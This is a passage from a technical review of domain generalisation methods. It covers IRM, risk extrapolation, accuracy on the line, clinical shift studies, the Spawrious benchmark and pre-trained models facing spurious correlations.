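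In that experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the reversed domain, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the search picked the network with the best minimum accuracy across the training domains and the reversed test domain. This is consistent with the earlier finding that IRM's accuracy drops to about 10% under ordinary validation.

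A large penalty weight is also risky, because a predictor that always answers 50% has zero slope in every domain and so incurs no penalty. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of training IRMv1 on Colored MNIST ended with a loss of 0.69 nats in both training and test, the same as guessing. Another way gave 0.62 in training and 0.69 in test. The paper's own variant of IRM reached a test loss of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for an oracle.

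Domains can also differ in ways that do not help IRM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used digits with two colours per label, in a ratio of 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM. If the labels shared no colours, then colour identified the label perfectly in both domains and only the frequency of each colour changed, so IRM had no basis for rejecting colour as a predictor.

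### Where the penalty and true invariance part ways

In Kamath and colleagues' two-feature version of Colored MNIST, any two domains with different colour agreement are enough for the original IRM condition to rule out every predictor except the shape-only predictor and the one that always outputs zero.

Other predictors also satisfy the practical penalty. Suppose shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The table gives squared-error losses (halved, as in the paper) when colour agreement falls to 10%.

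| Predictor | Loss in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Original IRM condition (shape only) | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| Practical penalty, strictly enforced | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 |

Strictly enforcing the penalty makes the predictor depend on colour more than the ERM predictor does. The penalty checks only one number per domain, the best overall scale of the output. The chosen predictor is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the average. Adding any number of training domains with at least 72% colour agreement does not change the solution.

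The damage was milder in neural networks. With squared error, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST and did about as well as ERM in this harder case.

Sampling error can also make strict enforcement fail. When shape agreement is exactly 75% in three training domains, it finds the shape-only predictor. But when Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, to imitate finite samples, strict enforcement returned the always-zero predictor. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but nobody has a principled way to choose λ from the training domains.

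Even with its original condition, IRM can select the wrong predictor when several predictors satisfy that condition. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that each have a stable relation to the label. The second is informative more often than the first in the training domains, but less often in some others. IRM picks the second because it gives lower training loss, although the first has lower worst-case risk.

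### Risk extrapolation

A simpler test compares the losses themselves. In Colored MNIST, ERM's predictor has a loss of about 0.29 in the "+90%" domain and 0.42 in the "+80%" domain, while the shape-only predictor has 0.56 in both. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which penalises the variance of the training risks:

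$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\ldots,R^m(f)\big).$$

A large β can raise the loss in every training domain, and Krueger and colleagues argue that this is sometimes necessary for good performance in other domains.

Their other method, MM-REx, makes the assumption behind this easier to see. Group DRO protects against mixtures of the training domains, with weights between 0 and 1. MM-REx also allows negative weights, down to a chosen limit. For example, a weight of 2 on the "+80%" domain and −1 on the "+90%" domain describes a domain with 70% colour agreement. With a limit of −2, MM-REx protects against agreement as low as 60% and produces the cautious predictor from the previous section. With a limit of −3, it protects against agreement as low as 50%, and the predictor ignores colour. The direction of the change thus comes from the training domains, but the choice of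 limit is an assumption about its size.

Equal risks can also be misleading, as a regression from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. The label Y equals a cause $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. $X_1$ and the label's noise each have a variance of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y by $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, so V-REx penalises it. Predicting Y by $X_2$ has an error of 1 in both, so a strict V-REx penalty favours the attribute $X_2$ over the cause. IRM does better because its condition rules out $X_2$, whose best multiplier is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second.

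Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish poor fit from inherent noise, and that IRM does better when some domains are noisier than others. They found that V-REx does better when the input distribution also shifts. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) thought V-REx lacked theoretical support and modified its penalty in *Risk Variance Penalization*. Their version finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions.

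### How many domains are enough

Colored MNIST has only one unstable attribute. When there are several unstable attributes, a learner can combine them so that their variations cancel. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a picture's background and lighting each have a score, which is a multiple of the label plus noise of variance 1. The multiples for background and lighting are 2 and 1 in the first training domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each score is unstable, but their sum is 3 times the label plus noise in both domains, so it passes IRM's test.

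The sum can also be more accurate in training than a truly stable feature. If a stable feature equals the label plus the same amount of noise as each score, it misclassifies 16% of pictures, while the sum misclassifies only 2%. In a new country where the multiples are −2 and −1, the sum would misclassify 98%. Adding training data from a country where both multiples are 2 would show that the sum is unstable, because no combination of the two scores is stable across that country and the original two.

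Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for a linear model with normally distributed features. Let $d_e$ be the number of unstable features and E the number of training domains. Apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if

$$E > d_e.$$

If there are no more training domains than unstable features, and the unstable features' averages in each domain are linearly independent, some predictor that uses those features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training risk than the best predictor that uses only stable features. Two domains are enough for one unstable attribute, as in Colored MNIST, but 100 unstable features require 101 domains. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires about 111 domains if there are also 10 stable features. DomainBed's data sets have between three and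 six domains each.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that IRM can fail with non-linear representations. A network could ignore the background in pictures resembling those from a training country and use it in all others. On the training data, this network would be almost identical to the ideal one, and its IRM penalty would be exponentially small in the number of unstable features. In a sufficiently different country it would behave like ERM, and its error rate could exceed 97% if the correlations there were also reversed strongly enough. The same argument applies to V-REx and similar objectives.

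The theorem shows that the objective permits such a network, but not that training produces one. It also requires the new domain's typical attribute values to be far from those seen in training with *either* label. An exact reversal of a training domain fails this requirement because it contains the same attribute values with the labels swapped. The theorem therefore covers a mixture of correlation shift and diversity shift, and does not apply to Colored MNIST.

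Kamath and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion for inputs with finitely many possible values. If the domains' probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter, meaning that their values on a small range determine their values everywhere, a learner can identify all the true invariances from almost any two domains. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so the learner cannot adjust weights until two attributes cancel. Continuous functions aren't enough, because in another of their examples even infinitely many domains from the first quarter of the parameter's range don't show what happens in the rest.

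### Recovering the attribute itself

The theorem behind causal balancing, from Wang and colleagues, instead gives conditions for recovering a hidden description of the image. The number of combinations of class and training domain must exceed the size of the description, and the combinations must differ enough, so ten hospitals with identical correlations would be no better than one. The theorem also assumes that the label and attribute determine the image apart from noise of a known form, and that the attribute's components are independent given the label.

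Under these conditions, the description covers everything in the image that the label does not determine. In Colored MNIST, that includes the digit, because a quarter of the labels do not match it. Recovering the description therefore does not show which part of it will change. Finding that out still requires comparing domains or using outside knowledge.

Without such restrictions, the stable features cannot be recovered. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, prove that different choices of these features can fit the same data from several domains equally well, even if the data includes deliberate changes of domain and records which images show the same object. Wang and colleagues' positive result therefore depends on assumptions about how images arise that the training domains cannot fully test.

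### Several attributes at once

Many methods enforce some kind of independence between the learned features and an attribute. The right kind depends on why the attribute and the label are linked. Kaur and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| Link between attribute and label | What holds for the stable features |
|---|---|
| None, as with rotation in Rotated MNIST | Independent of the attribute, with or without knowing the label |
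| The label influences the attribute, as with colour in Colored MNIST | Independent of the attribute once the label is known |
| A common cause influences both | Independent of the attribute before the label is known |
| Selection of the examples creates the link | Independent of the attribute once the label is known |

In Colored MNIST, shape and colour are correlated because both are correlated with the label. Forcing the features to be independent of colour across all images would discard information about the label, so the constraint has to apply only among images with the same label.

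When the label and the spurious attribute share a cause, the opposite is needed. Suppose a biopsy comes back positive either because the patient has a disease or because the sample was contaminated by a laboratory that also leaves a mark on its scans. Disease and mark are unrelated among patients in general, but among those with a positive biopsy, patients without the mark are more likely to have the disease. A constraint that compares patients with the same label would therefore penalise the correct feature.

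Kaur and colleagues prove that no single fixed constraint is valid in all these cases, so a data set with two kinds of attribute can need two constraints. They tested this on digits whose colour is correlated with the label and whose rotation varies independently of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. MMD matches the distribution of features across domains, and C-MMD does so within each class. CACM, their method, applies a suitable constraint to each attribute.

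| Method | Colour shift | Rotation shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

Every existing method in the table does worse than guessing when both attributes shift. IRM scores 50.0% under colour shift, with an uncertainty of only 0.1, which suggests that it had again learned to give the same answer for every input. CACM does much better under colour shift, but its 54.1% on the combined shift is still poor, and someone must supply the attributes and their type.

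The training data can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. It can distinguish the other three cases only if, among other conditions, it records every attribute and all the attributes linked to the label are of the same type. If the distribution of the stable features differs between domains, the valid constraints must also compare examples within a domain.

An example from Mahajan and colleagues shows that requiring a feature to have the same distribution within each class across training domains can rule out the stable feature. The label depends on whether a hidden stable feature c is positive. The inputs are $x_1 = c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, where α is 1 in one training domain and 2 in the other. The distribution of c differs between the domains so that, within each class, $x_1$ has the same distribution in both. A threshold on $x_1$ satisfies the constraint and classifies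 every training example correctly, but its accuracy is 62.5% in a new domain with α = 0. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ equals c, so it always predicts the label correctly, but it violates the constraint because the distribution of c within each class differs between the training domains.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, list what a predictor needs in order to be optimal in every domain. Two conditions are necessary. The predictor must be optimal in each training domain, and its representation must preserve all the information about the stable features. Optimality in training becomes sufficient, given certain assumptions, if any one of the following also holds:

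- The representation depends only on the stable features.
- The training domains together cover every combination of stable and unstable features.
- The predictor remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves the stable features unchanged.

Nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with few training domains. Vuong and colleagues argue that many specialised methods pursue these conditions in ways that undermine the necessary ones, for example by aligning features so strongly that they lose useful information. This would help explain why such methods often fail to beat ERM. The researchers add that averaging several models, which has improved benchmark results, tends to preserve this information.

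Their analysis assumes that the attribute adds nothing once the stable features are known, as in Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label. This assumption fails in Colored MNIST, because colour helps to predict which labels step 2 flipped. No predictor is optimal in both of its training domains, and the shape-only predictor is optimal in neither. Requiring optimality in the training domains would rule out the shape-only predictor, even though it has the smallest worst-case risk. It is therefore reasonable to protect training performance, as Vuong and colleagues advise, when the assumption holds, and to sacrifice it, as Krueger and colleagues are willing to do, when the assumption fails.

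Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, had earlier shown that invariance across the training domains is insufficient, partly because a representation can be invariant and still omit some of the label's causes. They therefore also learn a second representation for the unstable features. Together, the two representations must keep all the information about the label, and they must be independent of each other within each class and domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that, under these constraints, the invariant representation recovers all the causes in their model.

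The method fails if the unstable features predict the label in the same way in every training domain, since either representation could then appear to be the stable one. A user can detect this by fitting a separate classifier to each domain and checking whether the classifiers are interchangeable. Choosing between the two representations would still require outside knowledge or a domain where the correlation is different.

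## Do correlations reverse between real domains?

The reversed domains in Colored MNIST and in Li and colleagues' CelebA tests are artificial. If such domains are rare outside experiments, a worst case that includes them is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in use. Nastl and Hardt's study of tabular data suggests that reversed domains may be rare, because using every feature worked best in new domains.

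### Accuracy on the line

The broadest evidence that harmful reversals are rare is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on a shifted one. Miller, Taori and colleagues measured it with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained many models on the same distribution, varying the architecture, optimiser, random seed and amount of data. They tested each model on new data from that distribution and on data from a second one, then plotted its two accuracies as a point.

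Both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale the points often lay very close to a straight line. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of the same kind of photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. For wildlife photographs from new camera traps, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

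On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. More data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it. The models still lost accuracy in the new domain, sometimes a lot, but those that were more accurate in the training domain were usually more accurate in the new one too.

Many researchers found this reassuring. If models improved on the training distribution by exploiting attributes that mislead elsewhere, they should get worse elsewhere, as happens in Colored MNIST when a network switches from using shape to using colour. Miller and colleagues found no such trade-off in most of their comparisons.

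There was one exception among their real data sets. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently, and the task is to detect tumours. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. The line did not reverse, but accuracy at the familiar hospitals was almost useless for choosing a model for the new one.

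### What a benchmark must contain

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that most benchmarks show accuracy on the line because their test domains lack the kind of shift that would make a spurious attribute harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on such an attribute. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states the main condition in words. In the new domain, the attribute's correlation with the label must reverse, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to its noise.

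A small example shows why weakening alone may not be enough. Let the label be +1 for cows and −1 for camels. Each picture has a shape score, equal to the label plus noise of variance 1, and a background score, equal to b times the label plus independent noise of variance 1. In training b is 1, so the best classifier adds the two scores. Its accuracy in a new domain is $\Phi\big((1+b)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only shape has accuracy Φ(1) in every domain.

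| Strength of the background, b | Shape and background | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The background does harm only when b falls below about 0.41. Extra noise can also make it harmful, but if b stays at 1, the variance of the background's noise has to exceed 3 before the shape-only classifier does better. In a test domain with b = 0.7, the correlation has shifted and the classifier that uses the background loses accuracy, but it still does better than the shape-only classifier. A benchmark built on that domain would favour ERM over a method that successfully removed the background. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified, because they do not test what people use them to test.

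Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an audit of leading data sets, which found that all but a few display accuracy on the line. The image data sets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of shifts found in real applications. The audit also covered the online comments in Civil Comments and found that spurious correlations were a concern there too.

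The audit removes one reason for confidence in ERM, since good results on these benchmarks don't show that it would do well if a correlation reversed. But the same finding can also be used to defend ERM. Many of these data sets come from actual hospitals, cameras and websites, so if the new domains mostly contained no harmful reversal, that is some evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon. The evidence is weak, because each data set has only a handful of domains and they weren't chosen at random.

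Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect sign that a benchmark is misspecified. Suppose a second network's shape score is twice the label plus the same noise, and it too weights its cues in the best way for training. Its accuracy is 98.7% in training and 91.0% in the fully reversed domain, against 92.1% and 50.0% for the first network. The second network is better in both domains, so the two lie on a rising line. Yet both would do better in the reversed domain without the background, with the second reaching 97.7% and the first 84.1%. If the models in a study differ mainly in general quality, the line can slope upwards while the attribute harms all of them. The line disappears only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the attribute.

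### Subsets in which the line reverses

Another possibility is that the harm is present in existing test sets but averages hide it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for it using a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size that minimises the correlation, across models, between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the subset. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen size.

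The table shows the correlation across models on the full test set. It also shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Data set | Correlation on the full test set | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% |
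| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% |

The share was 30% for VLCS and 41% for a second Camelyon17 hospital. The effect was largest for X-rays. On 50,000 of the 71,433 images from the new hospital (70%), the correlation was −0.83, so models that did better on the training hospitals tended to do worse on these images. The effect was small in PACS, where diversity shift dominates.

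Choosing images by the models' errors could itself create the pattern. Suppose model A classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and model B classifies 850 correctly, because B corrects 100 of A's mistakes and makes 50 new ones. Without the 100 corrected images, A gets 800 of the remaining 900 right and B gets 750. The better model is therefore less accurate on a subset containing 90% of the test set, even if its new mistakes were due to chance. The size of such a subset does not measure how much harm an attribute does, since a large subset can simply mean that the better model's gains are concentrated in the images outside it.

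Several checks address this worry. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and reported correlations for the last 20%. Chance mistakes by one group of models would not recur in another, so the losses must fall systematically on the same images. The X-ray pattern weakened but persisted when the two groups came from different architecture families. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, led to the same conclusions. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets, and subsets chosen for being unlike the training images did not reproduce the negative correlation.

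The checks are less convincing about wrong labels. A more accurate model disagrees with wrong labels more often, so a subset full of labelling errors would also show a negative correlation. The researchers reply that the most frequently misclassified images have a correlation near zero. But in many of the smaller sets it is exactly zero, probably because no model classified any of the images correctly, leaving nothing to correlate. In some larger sets it fell to −0.44 for chest X-rays and −0.51 for a Camelyon17 hospital.

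Another of their experiments, on vision-language models, gives a better answer. These models learn from images paired with text and had no specific training on these tasks. Those with higher accuracy on the usual test data also tended to have higher accuracy on the selected images, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every image data set. Wrong labels should have affected these models too, so the negative correlation probably reflects something the other models learned from the training domains. The researchers warn against taking the positive correlation as proof that vision-language models are robust, because the models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither.

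What the models learned is harder to establish. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures tend to be infrared or show partly hidden bobcats, while the omitted ones tend to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. In the X-rays, the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race, medical devices and certain conditions of the lung lining. Healthy patients made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so a change in label frequencies cannot explain the result. Descriptions of the subsets written by language and vision models were inconsistent.

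OODSelect therefore shows that models which do better in the original domain fail systematically on some images from a new one. It does not show that correlations reverse between domains, because no hospital treats only the selected patients. Models that were more accurate in the original domain were also more accurate across all the patients at the new hospital. Some researchers conclude that a correlation which helps on average in a new domain is not spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues object that it can still harm the people in the subset, which matters if they have a particular disease or belong to a particular group. Both views are consistent with the data, and the choice between them depends on whether the worst case should cover subsets of patients or only whole domains.

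### Evidence from hospitals

The clearest examples of real attributes that should mislead a classifier come from medicine. Stanford HAI describes a network that learned to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Patients who still need a diagnosis have no tube, so the link between tube and disease disappears among the people for whom the classifier would be most useful. The classifier can miss these patients without any reversal of the correlation.

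A network can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and that pneumonia detectors often did worse at a new hospital. Recognising the hospital helps in training whenever the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues trained on two large collections in which 7.4% and 2.5% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. A classifier that recognised only the source of each image would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on the pooled data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Knowing the source would not help at any single new hospital, because all the X-rays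 there come from the same source.

Their study compared ERM with seven specialised methods on two tasks. One was to detect disease in X-rays from PadChest, the only one of their four collections from outside the United States. The other was to predict, from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, whether a patient would die in hospital, with the southern United States as the new domain.

They also added an artificial attribute to the intensive-care records, a copy of the label with a chosen error rate. The error rate averaged 10%, 30% or 50% over the training regions, with differences of ten percentage points between regions, and was 90% in the test region. The table gives AUROC for models chosen by training-domain validation.

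| Task | Trained in the test domain | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Eight X-ray labels together | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| Death in hospital | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Death, copy wrong 10% of the time in training | 0.963 | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| Death, copy wrong 30% of the time | 0.963 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| Death, copy wrong 50% of the time | 0.963 | 0.865 | 0.872 |

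The first three rows use the data as collected. The score for pneumonia detection fell by 0.12 at the new hospital, which is a serious drop, but the score for the combined task fell by only 0.03, and the score for predicting deaths did not fall. The pneumonia drop may not come from a spurious attribute, since the hospitals also differ in patients and equipment. CORAL had the best pneumonia score, but its lead over ERM was within the uncertainty of ERM's result. On the unmodified records of deaths, enforcing more invariance made the methods' predictions worse.

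Specialised methods clearly helped only with the most extreme artificial correlation, and even there the best of them scored below chance, while a model that ignored the copy would have scored about 0.87. The choice of validation data mattered more than the method. When Zhang and colleagues chose models using a separate region where the copy was wrong half the time, ERM's score rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best method reached 0.733.

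In a more realistic test, they sampled the X-rays so that pneumonia was much more common in men than in women in the training collections but equally common in both at the new hospital. ERM scored 0.640 and the best specialised method 0.653, compared with 0.840 for a model trained at that hospital. A large loss in performance can therefore occur when a correlation disappears without reversing, although part of this loss was present before the sampling. In the corresponding test on intensive-care patients, the link between gender and death reversed, and giving ERM the patient's gender as an input lowered its score from 0.766 to 0.652.

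These results support parts of both positions. Classifiers lose accuracy at new hospitals, and a strong reversal would severely reduce ERM's accuracy. But the researchers had to create the reversals, and methods designed to handle them recovered little of the lost accuracy on the unmodified data.

### Spawrious

Natural reversals are hard to find, so another approach is to build them from realistic pictures. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They used a captioning model to check that each picture contained a dog. The benchmark has two kinds of correlation, each at three levels of difficulty.

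In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own background, and all breeds share a beach background. In one training domain, 97% of bulldogs might be in the desert and 3% on the beach. In the other, the split might be 87% and 13%. Only the beach pictures have a background that gives no clue to the breed. In the test domain, every breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training.

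In the *many-to-many* version, pairs of breeds appear with pairs of backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only in deserts and on mountains. The pairs then swap backgrounds in the test domain. Lynch and colleagues compare this to two groups of animals that exchange territories when they migrate.

In the training data for the many-to-many version, the link between the pairs has no exceptions, so DRM cannot match a bulldog with a labrador on the same background, as it would try to do. Comparing the two training domains does not help either, because the link is perfect in both. A classifier could get every training picture right by using the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose within the pair, but it would then get every test picture wrong.

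The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of a small network pretrained on ImageNet. Random guessing would score 25%. MMD-AAE, like CORAL, aligns feature distributions across domains.

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.2 | 69.9 | 65.7 | 72.5 | 51.4 | 47.0 | 63.1 |
| IRM | 71.3 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 73.3 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 60.6 |
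| Group DRO | 68.7 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 63.5 |
| CORAL | 83.9 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 70.8 |
| MMD-AAE | 82.9 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 71.9 |

With a larger network, none of the methods Lynch and colleagues tested in 2023 exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version. ERM did much better than a classifier that relied on the background would have, so it had learned a good deal about the dogs. But the two methods that align features beat ERM by 8 to 9 points on average, whereas no method beat it by more than about one point on DomainBed. This fits the argument that benchmarks without reversals obscure real differences between methods. IRM did worse than ERM, although theory suggests it should do well.

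Spawrious measures how much a reversal lowers performance, but not how often reversals occur. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, and for most levels they searched at random among possible combinations of breed and background. The scores are therefore not typical of what would happen if the pairings of animals and backgrounds changed by chance.

### What a decisive survey would measure

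None of this evidence gives the proportion of real domains in which an attribute does more harm than good. To estimate it, researchers would have to draw domains at random from the places where people use a classifier, such as all the hospitals that might buy it. Stanford HAI reports advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for testing a method's robustness, but it would bias an estimate of the proportion because it selects domains in which something has gone wrong.

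The survey would measure how strongly the attribute correlates with the label in each domain, using the same labelling standard throughout so that differences in annotation aren't mistaken for changes in the correlation. It would then compare two versions of the same model, one trained as usual and one trained on balanced data. The dispute depends on the share of domains in which the balanced version performs better, and by how much. Neither averages over all domains nor the correlation between accuracies across models would be enough to resolve it.

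Showing that reversals are rare would take many more domains than usual. Finding no reversals in 22 randomly chosen domains would rule out a reversal rate above 13% with 95% confidence. In Colored MNIST, that is roughly the rate at which the colour-only rule breaks even on average accuracy. Someone concerned with the worst case might want to rule out a rate above 1%, which would take 299 domains without a reversal.

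The survey would also have to follow the same places over time, since a hospital's scanners or patients can change after it adopts a classifier. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations abruptly. The survey would still miss some attributes, because researchers cannot measure the stability of an attribute they have not identified. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note, people have so far been unable to see.

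## Does large-scale pre-training remove the dependence?

Developers now usually start from a network pre-trained on a huge collection of images or text, which probably includes many cows on beaches and camels on grass. If such a network already represents animals separately from their surroundings, the choice between the three positions might matter much less. Pre-training helps a great deal with unfamiliar styles, but the evidence on correlation shift is more mixed, partly because some tests could not have detected an improvement.

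### CLIP and EVA on two kinds of shift

Li and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, alongside their DRM experiments. They used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and EVA, an image network with a billion parameters. They kept each network fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using labels from the training domains. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the held-out domains. The first row is for an ordinary network tested on its training distribution.

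| Model | Colored MNIST | CelebA-HB | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, familiar distribution | 86.6 | 83.6 | 96.3 | 80.4 |
| ERM, new domain | 51.5 | 52.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| CLIP (largest version), new domain | 52.5 | 53.8 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| EVA, new domain | 51.3 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 90.7 |
| DRM, new domain | 71.2 | 66.1 | 84.8 | 65.7 |

On PACS and Office-Home, where diversity shift dominates, CLIP and EVA did better in an unseen style than the ordinary network did in a familiar one. On the two correlation-shifted data sets, they were hardly better than ERM. Li and colleagues concluded that large pre-trained models alleviate diversity shift but do not solve correlation shift well.

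Better features would hardly have changed the Colored MNIST result. Even if a network's features included shape and colour as two separate, perfectly accurate numbers, a linear classifier fitted to the "+90%" and "+80%" domains would still learn to predict from colour, like the best predictor derived earlier, and be 10% accurate in the reversed domain. With either of the other domains held out, it would predict from shape, as ERM did, and be 75% accurate. Its average over the three domains would be 53.3%, less than a percentage point above CLIP's 52.5%.

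CLIP's score is therefore no evidence against its features. If CLIP also got about 10% in the reversed domain, it must have averaged nearly 74% in the other two, which would mean that its features represent the digits well. Testing the features would require fitting the classifier to images in which colour is balanced across labels, as in last-layer retraining. Not all the images would need to be balanced. If more than about 29% of the training pool were, colour would agree with the label less often than shape does, and the best classifier would follow shape whenever the two disagreed.

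The experiment does show that pre-training cannot protect a classifier from skew in the labelled data it is later fitted to. Nothing in CLIP's training could indicate that "label 1" referred to the digit's shape, because only the skewed data gives that label a meaning. But when the label has an ordinary name, such as "cow", a vision-language model can classify images using what it learned about the word in pre-training, without any skewed training set.

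### Test-like images in the pre-training data

The success on PACS may also reflect what *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) calls domain contamination, where the pre-training data contains images in the style of the test domain, even if it contains none of the test images. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings, and applied it to a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web. This gave them one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did significantly worse on renditions. The researchers concluded that CLIP's earlier success came from training on similar pictures, not from an ability to generalise to new styles.

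Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, describe the success of large pre-trained models at domain generalisation as often an "illusion" for this reason. That is too strong for someone who only needs a model that recognises sketches, because it doesn't matter to them how the model learned to do so. But if the pre-training data included sketches, they are no longer an unseen domain, so a good score on them doesn't show how the model would handle a style missing from that data.

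The same mechanism could help with correlation shift if pre-training supplied the missing counterexamples. But as with ordinary training, a larger sample from the same web does not necessarily contain a larger share of them.

### SpuriVerse

Vision-language models can also pick up misleading correlations during pre-training itself. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for these in models that had received no training for a particular task. They worked backwards from mistakes:

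1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, taken from existing benchmarks. It answered 11,225 incorrectly.
2. They asked GPT-4o whether a misleading feature could explain each mistake. It accepted 1,717 cases, and human annotators kept 194 of those.
3. For each remaining case, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
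4. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

This left 124 cases. In one, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing. In another, the model mistakes a mannequin for a real person. For each case, the finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the original image and the ten generated images that include the misleading feature.

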